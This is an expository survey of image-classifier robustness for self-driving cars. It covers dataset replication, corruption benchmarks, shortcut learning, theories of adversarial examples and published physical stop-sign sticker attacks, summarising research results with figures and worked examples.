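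Classifiers can lose accuracy even when test images do not deliberately depart from the training data, as odd poses do. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet that were meant to differ as little as possible from the original data. They repeated the original procedure with pictures from the same sources. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%.

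The ranking of the models hardly changed between the old ImageNet test set and the new one, and each point of accuracy gained on the old set came with about 1.1 points on the new one. This is evidence against the suspicion that years of competition had fitted the models to the old test pictures, because the newest models would then have lost the most accuracy. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder.

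Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) explain why in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*. To keep the difficulty equal, Recht and colleagues had matched old and new pictures by the share of annotators who agreed that a picture showed its class. With only about ten annotators per picture, that share is a noisy measurement. Engstrom and colleagues compare the problem to flipping many fair coins ten times each. A few will land heads every time and look like two-headed coins. Similarly, some unclear pictures scored high by chance and entered the new test set.

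When 40 annotators judged each picture, they agreed with the label 85.2% of the time for the old ImageNet pictures and 80.7% for the new ones. Correcting for this difference left an estimated 3.6 points (plus or minus 1.5) of the original 11.7-point drop unexplained. Most of the drop therefore came from pictures that people also found less clear. This is weak evidence of a data void, but it means that a published accuracy depends on how people selected the test pictures, whereas a camera on a moving car records whatever is in front of it.

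For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) had workers photograph objects in their own homes, with instructions that randomly set each object's rotation, background and viewpoint. The dataset has 50,000 photographs of 313 classes, 113 of which also occur in ImageNet. On those shared classes, the performance of six well-known networks from 2012 to 2018 dropped by 40–45% from ImageNet to ObjectNet. The newer networks did better on both test sets, but the gap stayed large.

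Unlike the experiment with rotated buses, ObjectNet uses real photographs, and most of the objects are centred and unobstructed. But the reported drop in accuracy combines the effects of three changes, so it doesn't show how much each one matters. Another limitation is that the objects are household items such as chairs and teapots.

### Snow, blur and noise

ImageNet-C is the standard test for unfamiliar conditions. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced it, applying 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet's photographs, each at five levels of severity. The corruptions include sensor noise, motion blur, snow, frost on the lens, fog and heavy file compression. Networks are not supposed to be trained on these corruptions before they are tested.

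A projected-gradient attack looks for the worst change within a budget, whereas ImageNet-C measures average performance over damage that has nothing to do with the particular network. For each corruption c, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up the network's error rates E over the five severities s and divide by the same sum for AlexNet:

CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c)

The mean corruption error is the average over the 15 corruptions, scaled so that AlexNet scores 100. ResNet-50, a much better network from a few years later, scored 76.7. It did best on changes in brightness (57) and fog (66), and worse on snow and motion blur (both 78) and frosted glass (89). On uncorrupted photographs ResNet-50 made 55% as many errors as AlexNet, so it lost much of its advantage on corrupted ones.

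Hendrycks and Dietterich also measured how much the error rate rises from clean to corrupted images. Suppose one network's error rate goes from 20% to 50% and another's from 40% to 65%. The first network is better in both conditions, but its error rate rises by 30 points, compared with 25 for the second. By this measure, they found almost no progress from AlexNet to ResNet. The absolute error rate matters more for a car that must not enter a fog bank at full speed, but the rise matters to anyone who plans to predict performance in fog from tests in clear weather.

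The survey *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes an objection that benchmarks like ImageNet-C underestimate robustness in many applications, because they treat each image as the network's first with that kind of damage, even if it has already processed many. The objection seems fair for a long drive in fog, where a car's classifier processes thousands of foggy frames and could in principle adjust to them. It seems weaker for the first second of glare after a tunnel, when the classifier has had little time to adjust.

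The artificial weather could also be wrong in the other direction. The program draws fog as a random cloud pattern, while real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. Anyone relying on the test for driving would have to check that artificial and real fog affect a network in the same way.

### Larger networks and more data

Newer networks do considerably better than the ones in these early experiments. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models with training sets of 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They used six groups of changes: random perturbations, two kinds of geometric mask laid over the picture, manipulations with objects from the COCO photo collection, the ImageNet-C corruptions, and artistic renditions of ImageNet classes. They call all of these attacks, including changes such as snow that can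 occur without an attacker, and report the average attack success rate over the six groups.

ResNet-50 was near the bottom, with a rate approaching 50%. The best model, DINOv2-G, had a rate of 10.3%. It belongs to a family trained on carefully selected, unlabeled pictures. The vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with text, had mixed results. Two large SigLIP models nearly matched DINOv2-G after training on roughly 155 times as much data. Many of the CLIP models, which choose among sentences such as "a photo of a fox", did worse than the size of their training sets would suggest.

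The attack success rate was about 3.2 points lower for each tenfold increase in training data and about 13.4 points lower for each tenfold increase in model size. Each figure partly reflects the other factor, because larger models usually get larger training sets (the correlation was 0.59). When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, the reduction was 0.46 points for a tenfold increase in data and 12.5 points for a tenfold increase in model size.

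| Fall in attack success rate, in points | Each factor alone | Both fitted together |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more training data | 3.2 | 0.46 |
| Ten times larger model | 13.4 | 12.5 |

The largest training set is about 18,000 times the size of the smallest. Going from the smallest to the largest would add about 13 points according to the first estimate and about 2 according to the second. The second estimate probably understates the benefit of more data. The 36 models also differ in design, training method and how carefully people selected the pictures, and no fit to so few models can separate the effects of all these differences. When the researchers compared CLIP models of identical design, those trained on more data were almost always more robust.

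None of these attacks used gradients, so the results don't show whether large models also resist the optimised changes described in the previous section. Zimmerli and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. After they retrained ResNet-50 on masked pictures, it handled masks with new shapes and rotations but not new colours.

For comparison, six people sorted masked photographs into ten easy classes, with 25 pictures at each level of difficulty, and averaged over 93% correct at every level. At the heaviest masking, even the best models misclassified about 13% of the pictures that people could identify. Six participants are enough to show that people could still recognize the pictures, but too few to measure a gap of a few percentage points between people and models.

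### Obstacles and edited scenes on the road

ImageNet doesn't label lanes, and its classes differ from those a driving system uses, so researchers have built separate tests for things that don't belong on a road. Fishyscapes uses street scenes with foreign objects inserted, as well as photographs of real objects. SegmentMeIfYouCan collects photographs of unusual objects and obstacles, and CODA gathers scenes with uncommon objects from existing driving datasets. The first two mainly test whether a method can flag unfamiliar pixels, not whether it can name the object.

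A newer approach, used by Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues (2026) in *SEFAR*, edits familiar scenes. It starts with a rule, such as "if a vehicle is within ten metres ahead in the same lane, do not accelerate", and 100 pictures for which the network's output satisfies it. An image-editing model then makes ten edited versions of each picture, changing one feature that should be irrelevant, which gives 1,000 test pictures per feature. Automatic checks suggested that about 93% of the edited pictures still met the rule's condition.

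One study tested three networks: one that steers and accelerates a simulated car, an experimental NASA rover's detector of people and traffic cones, and one that marks large rocks in photographs from Mars. A dust storm, which the Mars data didn't contain, made the last network fail in 2.4% of cases, but strong wind and sun glare caused no failures.

The driving network did far worse. One rule was that it must not steer left when it was in the leftmost lane and not at an intersection. When the editing model changed the whole background, the network's output followed the rule in only 9.7% of the pictures. The failure rate was 29.1% when only the lighting changed, 26.7% when only a traffic-light pole changed, and 51.3% when both changed.

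Mozumder and colleagues read this as evidence that combined changes amplify the weakness, but their results hardly show an extra effect of the combination itself. If the two changes caused failures independently, one would expect a failure rate of 1 − (0.709 × 0.733), or 48%, when both were present. The observed rate was only slightly higher, at 51.3%. In another of their tests, a combination did less harm than one of its parts, with a failure rate of 39.7% for a green vehicle ahead and 25.5% for a green truck. Rare combinations may still be dangerous simply because they add a second source of error.

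In the retained tests, 16.3% of the edited pictures caused a failure. This average excludes several rule-feature pairs for which the first round found no failures, so it overstates how fragile the networks were overall. The driving network was also trained on simulator data, and the editing model may have changed the pictures' appearance in ways that were not requested.

### Shortcuts

The green vehicle is a useful case because, under the rule, a car ten metres ahead is an obstacle whatever its colour. The network had followed the rule in every original picture, but it accelerated in 39.7% of the pictures in which the vehicle ahead had been changed to green and 11.3% of those in which it had been changed to blue.

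This looks like shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a cue that accompanies the right answer in the training pictures but isn't the reason for it. Training reinforces any cue that lowers the loss, and a shortcut lowers it as well as the real cue does as long as the two occur together. The blue water in the "starfish" pattern is probably another example. Objects in ImageNet often appear on typical backgrounds, so Barbu and colleagues designed ObjectNet to break such links.

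One guess is that green caused failures because the network had linked it with traffic lights and therefore with accelerating. But blue caused some failures too, and Mozumder and colleagues measured how much colour affects the network's output without tracing the cause inside the network.

Shortcuts make it hard to tell a void from ordinary data. The training set may contain many vehicles and many green things, but too few green vehicles directly ahead to make the colour useless as a cue. Developers would probably not think to count those until the network had failed on them.

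### What an average leaves out

Average accuracy can hide a void in the training data even when the test set includes the kinds of pictures that were missing. Suppose a test set has 100,000 pictures of vehicles and street objects, of which 100 show the objects in random poses and the rest show ordinary views. Alcorn and colleagues measured accuracies of 83.23% on ordinary views and 3.09% on random poses. At those rates, overall accuracy would be 83.15%, less than a tenth of a percentage point below the accuracy on ordinary views alone.

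Engineers can keep average accuracy from hiding failures on particular kinds of pictures by reporting the accuracy for each kind separately, provided that they have identified the kinds and collected enough pictures of each. Often they haven't, because the test pictures usually come from the same collection as the training pictures. If that collection has no pictures of burning vehicles, the average accuracy doesn't reflect how the classifier handles them.

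Purpose-built tests have the same limitation, since they sample only the gaps their designers imagined. The 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C include frosted glass but not smoke, rain or glare. Mozumder and colleagues reduced this limitation slightly by having a vision-language model describe what had changed in the pictures that caused failures. The model identified teal vehicles as a problem, although nobody had put teal on the list. But this was possible only because people had already asked for changes to the vehicle ahead. Estimating how many situations nobody has asked about is a separate statistical problem, which a larger set of edited pictures doesn't solve.

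## Theories of why both failures occur

Researchers still disagree about what causes adversarial examples. Some attribute them to the training data, others to the geometry of large images or to the way a network stores what it has learned. Failures from data voids seem less mysterious, because training never corrects a network's answers on pictures that aren't in the training data. But this doesn't explain why the network is so often confident in those answers.

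### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that attacks work because networks have learned something true about the data. They call any function that turns a picture into a number a feature. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if, averaged over the data,

E[y·f(x)] > 0

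so that it tends to have the right sign. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even after an attacker makes the worst allowed change δ to each picture:

E[min_δ y·f(x + δ)] > 0

A fragile, or "non-robust", feature helps classify ordinary pictures but becomes misleading when an attacker alters them within a set limit. Suppose a feature averages 0.2 on cats and −0.2 on dogs, and a change within the limit can move it by 0.5. An attacker can then push the average for cats down to −0.3. Ordinary training does not distinguish fragile features from robust ones, because both lower the loss.

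To test whether such features exist in real pictures, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on pictures with wrong labels.

1. They took an ordinary network and attacked every training picture until the network gave a chosen wrong class. On CIFAR-10 the changes had an L2 norm of at most 0.5 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, or about two 8-bit steps per value if spread evenly.
2. They relabelled each picture with that wrong class, so a person would see, for example, a cat labelled "dog".
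3. They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

The wrong class was chosen at random in one version, while in another every picture of a given class received the same wrong label. The table gives the accuracy on ordinary test pictures.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Reduced version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
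| Attacked pictures, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked pictures, one wrong label per class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The network in the last row got 43.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures right, where guessing would give 10%. It must have learned from the tiny changes, because a network that learns from visible shapes should call ordinary cats dogs if all the cats it trained on were labelled "dog". The changes therefore contain patterns that also occur in ordinary pictures of the labelled class.

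The theory also explains transfer, since separately trained networks can learn the same fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those pictures.

The attacks may have added some ordinary visible evidence to the pictures. To test this, Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a simple classifier on ten features that he could prove were robust. With the random wrong labels, it reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary pictures, so some evidence had leaked. With one wrong label per class, it reached 6.81%, below chance, so leakage can't explain the 43.7%.

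Nakkiran (2019) raised a more serious objection in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He made adversarial examples that fooled one CIFAR-10 network while ten others still gave the right answer. They fooled their target 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, while examples made with ordinary projected gradient descent fooled the newly trained network 52.1% of the time. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with his examples, the network trained on them classified only 2.5% of ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 23.7% when the examples came from ordinary projected gradient descent. His examples seem to exploit quirks of a single network.

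Nakkiran also built a task without fragile features. Each picture was all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple rule would withstand changes of 0.9 per pixel value on a scale from −1 to 1. But after a network had fitted 99.9% of the training labels, changes of 0.01 flipped its answer on almost every test picture. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust, so the fragility came from memorising the wrong labels.

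Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that they had claimed removing a network's quirks would not be enough, not that fragile features were the only cause. That narrower claim seems consistent with Nakkiran's experiments.

It is less clear how far fragile features count as real features. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that they are of little use to networks that learn without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of a picture. The researchers suggest that fragile features are closer to shortcuts for one style of training than to real features.

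The changes can also be meaningful to people. Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, averaged the changes that attacks on 270 networks made to the same photograph. The average showed a faint negative of the object, such as the outline of a shark. People who saw only these averaged changes picked the right class out of 20 about 80.7% of the time. The changes from a single network look like noise, so an attack may seem alien partly because noise covers an ordinary shape.

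### Why many dimensions bring errors close

A second group of theories attributes adversarial examples to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, regardless of what the images show. In these theories, even a small region of such a space is close to nearly every point, so a classifier that gets only a small share of inputs wrong still has an error close to nearly every input.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues studied adversarial examples in *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), using points on a sphere instead of pictures. On a sphere in three dimensions, errors covering 1% of the surface can all lie in a cap around the north pole. A point on the equator is then about 1.27 radii from the nearest error.

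In 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 picture, errors covering the same 1% of the sphere are much closer to a typical point. Each coordinate of a random point on the sphere has a standard deviation of only 1/√3,072, or 0.018 of the radius, so nearly all the surface lies close to the equator. A cap containing 1% of the surface begins 2.33 standard deviations above the equator, at 0.042 of the radius. Gathering the errors into a cap keeps them as far as possible from the other points, so at least half the sphere is within about 0.042 radii of an error wherever the errors lie. By comparison, two random points are typically 1.41 radii apart.

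Shafahi, Huang and colleagues extended this kind of argument to the cube of all possible pixel values in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018). Such results don't show that robust vision is impossible.

- They assume that the data spread widely through the space. Natural pictures don't, since neighbouring pixels resemble each other and most combinations of pixel values are static. On a sphere with 20 dimensions, a cap with 1% of the surface begins about half a radius from the equator.
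- They start from a given error rate. A classifier that makes no errors at all escapes them, and a lower error rate pushes the nearest error outwards, though slowly.
- People receive images with at least as many dimensions and rarely fall for these changes. The evidence on people isn't perfectly clean, however. Menn and colleagues cite an experiment in which adversarial changes lowered people's accuracy by about 10% when they saw each picture for only 60 to 70 milliseconds.

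In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (February 2026), Daniely and Mehalel proved a result about the network rather than the data. Their theorem covers convolutional networks, a standard design for vision that applies the same small set of weights at every position in a picture. The networks are untrained, with random weights, and the sign of the output gives one of two answers. For a given input x, one gradient step flips the answer with probability at least 0.95. If most of the n values in x are well away from zero, the step's length is on the order of ‖x‖/√n.

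In the proof, the output is, with high probability, at most some constant a in size, and its gradient has a length of at least C. Within a distance of 2a/C, the gradient changes by no more than C/3, so its length is still at least 2C/3. Following the gradient for that distance moves the output by at least (2C/3) × (2a/C) = 4a/3, which is more than a, so the sign must flip.

Earlier work had proved this for non-convolutional networks. For convolutional networks, it had proved the result only for larger changes and had given no method of finding them. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, 1/√n is about 0.26%, close to the 0.19% that DeepFool needed on GoogLeNet. The agreement may be a coincidence, because the theorem leaves out a constant that depends on the network.

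The theorem is about sensitivity rather than mistakes, because an untrained network's answers mean nothing. It requires a fixed number of layers, layers that don't widen too much, and smooth activation functions, which excludes the common ReLU (the step that sets negative values to zero). But it shows that a network can be this sensitive before it has seen any data, so fragile features can't be the whole explanation. The theorem doesn't address whether training preserves the sensitivity.

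### Storing more features than there is room for

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network stores more features in a layer than the layer has numbers. A layer with 20 numbers can hold 20 features in directions at right angles to each other. It can hold many more if their directions overlap slightly and most features are absent from most pictures. Only a few features are then active at once, so the interference between them usually stays small.

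An attacker can activate many features together. If the "pedestrian" feature overlaps by 0.05 with each of 100 others, increasing each of those by 0.1 raises "pedestrian" by 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5. Many small changes also add up in the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, but here they add up inside the network and can do so again at every layer.

Gorton and Lewis tested this on a toy network that squeezes 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstructs them. They trained 30 versions, varying how often the features were present. Rarer features led to more superposition, and the networks became more vulnerable, apart from one dip where the features settled into opposite pairs. The influence also ran the other way in these toy networks, since training them on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs reduced the superposition.

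Gorton and Lewis could not set or directly measure the amount of superposition in a real network, ResNet18. As a proxy, they measured how well a second network could reconstruct ResNet18's internal activations from a few features at a time. The second network did better on versions of ResNet18 that others had trained to resist attacks. Gorton and Lewis saw no explanation for this except superposition's effect on robustness, but the theory of Ilyas and colleagues seems to offer another. If robust training makes a network drop its fragile features, fewer features remain to reconstruct. Superposition would then fall as a by-product, and the experiment couldn't show whether the network became robust because it lost fragile features or because it had less superposition.

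### How much of image space counts as a cat

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, ask how large a region a network assigns to each class. They define the perceptual manifold of a class c as the set of all possible pictures to which the network gives that class with more than 90% confidence:

{x ∈ [0, 1]ᴰ : p(c | x) > 0.9}

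where D is the number of pixel values. To sample from this set, their program starts with a picture of uniform random noise, follows the gradient that raises the probability of c, and stops when it passes 90%. They repeated this up to a million times and measured how many dimensions the resulting pictures fill. Their main measure is the participation ratio

d = (Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ²

where λⱼ is the variance of the pictures along the j-th of D perpendicular directions. If the variance is equal in k directions and zero in the rest, d equals k.

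For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. It was about 10 for natural pictures of one class, and a second measure, based on distances between neighbouring pictures, gave about 20. On ImageNet, the confident regions of a standard ResNet-50 filled over 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions, compared with about 20 for natural pictures. The vision-language model CLIP gave a similar result for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters.

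Salvatore and colleagues argue that such a large region must pass close to every picture, including pictures of other classes. They make this precise with a toy model, in which the region is an ellipsoid of dimension d placed at random in the cube of possible pictures. The expected squared distance from a random picture to it is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max{0, √(d/6) − R}²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term counts the directions in which the ellipsoid has no width. In each of them, the picture and the ellipsoid's centre are two independent random values between 0 and 1, whose squared difference averages 1/6. The second term is the distance left within the ellipsoid's own directions if it is too small to reach the picture.

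The first term is about 509 when d = 20 and 2 when d = 3,060. With the second term included, Salvatore and colleagues give a squared distance of about 50 for a region that fills every dimension. An attack that may change each of the 3,072 values by up to 8/255 can cover a squared distance of at most 3,072 × (8/255)², or about 3. So the toy model explains why higher-dimensional regions are closer, but not why they are close enough for a standard attack to reach.

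The theory predicts that robust networks have smaller regions. Salvatore and colleagues checked 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench and found that the regions' dimension fell as robust accuracy rose, to about 250 for the most robust. Lower-dimensional regions also lay farther from random noise. For a few classes with unusually low dimension, such as deer at 80, the sampled pictures began to look like the animal.

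The study found a correlation between lower dimension and robustness, but it did not test whether reducing the dimension directly improves robustness. Training on attacked pictures could cause both. The correlation is also loose in places, since one network with 43.21% robust accuracy still had dimensions between 1,397 and 3,016, depending on the class. The fixed 90% confidence threshold could also make the robust network's region look smaller. Standard networks are often at least 95% confident on ordinary pictures, but robust ones are typically only 60 to 70% confident when they are right, so the same threshold selects ordinary confidence in a standard network and extreme confidence in a robust one.

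The random noise used as a starting point also affects the participation ratio. Uniform noise varies equally in all 3,072 directions, so a million samples of it, with no network involved, would have a ratio of about 3,072/(1 + 3,072/1,000,000), or 3,063, close to the measured value of about 3,060. If the program barely has to alter the noise before the network classifies it as a cat, the samples mostly keep the dimension of the noise. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes the same bias in measurements inside language models, where evenly spread noise pushes the ratio towards its maximum. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) shows that small samples also distort the ratio, though the effect is slight with a million samples.

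Nearly every noise picture is close to one that the classifier confidently labels "cat", which is remarkable even though the search starts from noise. But the estimate describes the part of the region nearest to noise. The link between distance and dimension may also come partly from the method, because the farther the program has to move a picture, the less of the original noise remains.

An earlier study independently supports the high dimension. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (2022), Fort, Cubuk and colleagues started from training pictures of other classes and allowed changes only within a random flat slice of the space. They looked for the slice with the fewest dimensions that still contained a picture the network gave at least 50% probability for the target class. In three dimensions, a random line will usually miss another line but hit a plane. Similarly,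 if a slice with few dimensions hits the region of such pictures, the region must have many dimensions. The estimate was above 3,000 dimensions for all ten CIFAR-10 classes.

But they found the opposite trend. Networks with higher-dimensional regions were more robust to random noise and to the images in CIFAR-10-C, a test set that applies 15 kinds of corruption to CIFAR-10 pictures. The two studies use different measures and thresholds, so they don't strictly contradict each other. Still, a theory that treats high dimension as the cause of fragility has to explain why it accompanies robustness to noise and corruption but not to adversarial examples.

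### Why confidence can grow away from the data

The clearest theoretical result on data voids concerns ReLU networks. A simple example is a ReLU network that has learned to tell cars from lorries using one input, the vehicle's length x in metres. Its scores are max(0, 6 − x) for "car" and max(0, x − 6) for "lorry", and softmax turns them into probabilities.

| Vehicle | Car score | Lorry score | Answer and confidence |
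|---|---|---|---|
| Car, 4 m | 2 | 0 | Car, 88.1% |
| Lorry, 8 m | 0 | 2 | Lorry, 88.1% |
| Lorry, 12 m | 0 | 6 | Lorry, 99.8% |
| Tram, 30 m | 0 | 24 | Lorry, over 99.9999% |

The training data contained no trams, yet the network is more confident about the tram than about any lorry in that data. Training caused this only indirectly. Separating the classes required a slope between 4 and 12 metres, and that slope continues beyond 12 metres.

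Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in 2019 that a ReLU network's confidence generally approaches 100% as an input moves away from the origin in a fixed direction. A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of pieces, and within each piece every score is a weighted sum. The moving input eventually enters a last piece and stays there, and from then on the scores grow at constant rates. Unless the scores of the leading classes grow at exactly the same rate, the gap between them widens without limit, which drives the confidence towards 100%.

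Real pictures can't move outwards forever, because pixel values stop at 0 and 255. A photograph of a mattress lies within the same range as the training pictures, and the theorem doesn't give the network's confidence there. Experiments are better evidence for inputs within that range. Nguyen and colleagues found pictures resembling static that received high confidence, and Salvatore and colleagues found confident regions all around random noise. The theorem mainly rules out the hope that a ReLU network with an ordinary softmax output would become unsure by itself as inputs grow stranger.

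### Robustness as a shortage of data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, connect adversarial examples with missing data. They studied a simple model in which each class is a cloud of points normally distributed around its own centre. They proved that, in this model, learning to classify under attack can take far more examples than learning to classify ordinary inputs, whatever the training method. They found that the number needed under attack grows at least in proportion to √n, where n is the number of values in each input.

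When a classifier estimates each class's average picture from few examples, its estimate for every pixel is slightly wrong. These errors largely cancel on ordinary pictures, but the fast gradient sign method makes them all count against the classifier, so each estimate has to be accurate by itself, which takes more examples. If n is the number of color values in a picture, √n is 55 for CIFAR-10 pictures and 388 for pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, about seven times as large.

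Real pictures don't form such clouds, so results about the clouds may not apply to them. For example, *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) shows that a classifier trained on data of this kind against an arbitrarily strong attacker can still reach perfect accuracy on ordinary inputs, which doesn't happen with CIFAR-10. But Schmidt and colleagues found a similar gap in experiments on standard image collections.

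The extra examples may not need labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits the error under attack into ordinary inaccuracy and how often the answer changes when an attacker alters the picture. The second part can be measured without knowing the right answer, so unlabelled pictures can help reduce it. This would make the shortage less severe for a company whose cars record far more video than people could label.

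### One failure or two

If robustness depends partly on data, an adversarial example might be just another data void, one that someone has deliberately searched for. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues linked the two most closely in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), by comparing attacks with random noise.

Suppose a classifier errs on 1% of the noisy copies of a picture, where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel value. If the boundary of the error region is roughly flat, it must lie 2.33 standard deviations from the picture, a distance of 0.233. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a typical noise pattern has a length of 0.1 × √150,528, or about 39. The nearest error is therefore about 167 times closer than a typical noisy copy. The same boundary can produce both a 1% error rate under noise and errors from tiny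 adversarial changes, and moving it away from the picture would reduce both. Fort and colleagues cite this work in treating robustness to noise as a useful predictor of robustness to attacks.

The link between adversarial examples and training-data voids is weaker for voids that don't resemble noise. An image of an overturned bus differs from one of an upright bus by far more than a small perturbation, so proving that no small change can alter the classifier's answer for the upright bus doesn't show that it will recognize the overturned one. Shortcut learning may be a better common cause. A network that accelerates towards green vehicles and one that relies on a fragile texture have both learned a cue that worked in the training data but that a person would ignore. The remedies differ, though, because training on more pictures of green vehicles would reduce reliance on the color but not on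 the texture.

Results from Salvatore and colleagues also suggest that reducing one failure can leave much of the other. One of their networks had a robust accuracy of 60.04%, compared with 0% for the standard network. But for most classes, the pictures it labelled with over 90% confidence looked like noise, and only those for dogs and horses were recognisable. Conversely, CLIP learned from a huge and varied collection of pictures, which should leave fewer voids, but it remains vulnerable to small adversarial changes.

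## Altered signs and objects, tested on research models and production cars

An attacker can put stickers on a stop sign without access to a car's computer, but the stickers have to work through a camera the attacker doesn't control, from every position the car passes through as it approaches.

### What a physical change must survive

An attack on an image file alters one fixed picture, but on a road the picture keeps changing. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) lists the main difficulties of attacking a physical object. A sign covers more pixels as the car gets closer, and it looks narrower from the side. Light, weather and dirt change its colours. The attacker can alter the sign but not the trees or houses behind it, whereas most digital attacks alter the background too. Printers reproduce colours only roughly,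 and the camera adds noise and adjusts the exposure before the network receives the picture.

A change of one step on the 0–255 scale, like the one that made a classifier label the panda a gibbon, would be unlikely to survive all this. Physical attacks therefore tend to use changes that people can see but are likely to ignore. Eykholt and colleagues made their stickers look like graffiti for this reason.

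The principle behind most of these attacks is to look for a change that works on average over many views. If T is a randomly chosen view, with its own distance, angle and lighting, the search tries to make

E_T[loss(T(x + δ), l)]

small, where x is the sign, δ is the change to it, and the loss is small when the network gives the wrong label l.

Suppose a network scores "stop" two points above every other class at 5, 15 and 30 metres. Pattern A cuts that lead by six points at 5 metres but does nothing at the other two distances, while pattern B cuts it by three points at all three. A search that uses only the picture from 5 metres picks A, which changes the label in just one of the three views. A search that averages over all three distances picks B, which cuts the lead by an average of three points to A's two and changes the label in every view.

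A computer can simulate different views of a sign by shrinking, tilting and darkening a picture of it. Eykholt and colleagues also used photographs of real signs, because a simulation may miss physical effects.

### The dispute over moving cameras

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio ran an early physical test in 2016. They altered ImageNet photographs, printed them and photographed the prints with a phone. A network still misclassified many of the resulting pictures, although the researchers had not designed the alterations to work from different views.

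In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) objected that a phone held close to a print takes one picture from one position, whereas a car's camera photographs a sign from many positions. They photographed stop signs from a car, altered the pictures with three digital attacks on the object detector YOLO, and printed the altered signs on A4 paper. The prints were small, so photographing them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres was like photographing a real sign from a few metres away.

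At 0.5 metres, the detector found 65% of the unaltered printed signs and 29% of those altered by a multi-step gradient attack. At 1.5 metres, it found 28% and 27%. The attack made little difference at the longer distance because the detector already missed most of the unaltered signs, leaving few detections to prevent.

Prints designed to fool a separate sign classifier, by contrast, reduced detection more from further away. At 0.5 metres, YOLO detected 47% of the prints made with a one-step attack, compared with 67% of the unaltered versions. At 1.5 metres, it detected 7% and 30% respectively. Lu and colleagues attributed this to the patterns being coarser and so easier to make out from further away. Distance therefore doesn't make every pattern ineffective, though a given pattern may work only within a certain range.

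The researchers then attached printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a webcam on the windscreen. YOLO labelled one altered sign a "sports ball" in two frames and labelled it correctly in the rest. The researchers argued that a car that took a majority vote over recent frames would almost always identify the sign correctly. They acknowledged that their attack may have been weak, since it tried to suppress all the detector's outputs instead of concentrating on the stop sign. They left open whether someone could make a pattern that works from most positions.

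Eykholt and colleagues showed that someone could alter a stop sign so that a sign classifier, at least, would label it a speed limit sign. They trained two networks, LISA-CNN on 17 types of American sign and GTSRB-CNN on German signs, with American stop signs substituted for the German ones. For the stationary tests, they photographed each altered stop sign from 15 positions, at distances of 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres) and angles of up to 60 degrees. For the moving tests, they filmed from a car approaching at up to 20 mph and classified every tenth frame. The table gives the share of pictures given the speed limit label the attackers had chosen.

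| Change to the stop sign | Network | Stationary camera | Moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the sign | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers like graffiti lettering | LISA-CNN | 66.7% | not reported |
| Stickers like abstract art | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers like abstract art | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |

If the classifier gives about 85% of the frames the same wrong label, a majority vote will choose that label, so the safeguard Lu and colleagues proposed would fail here.

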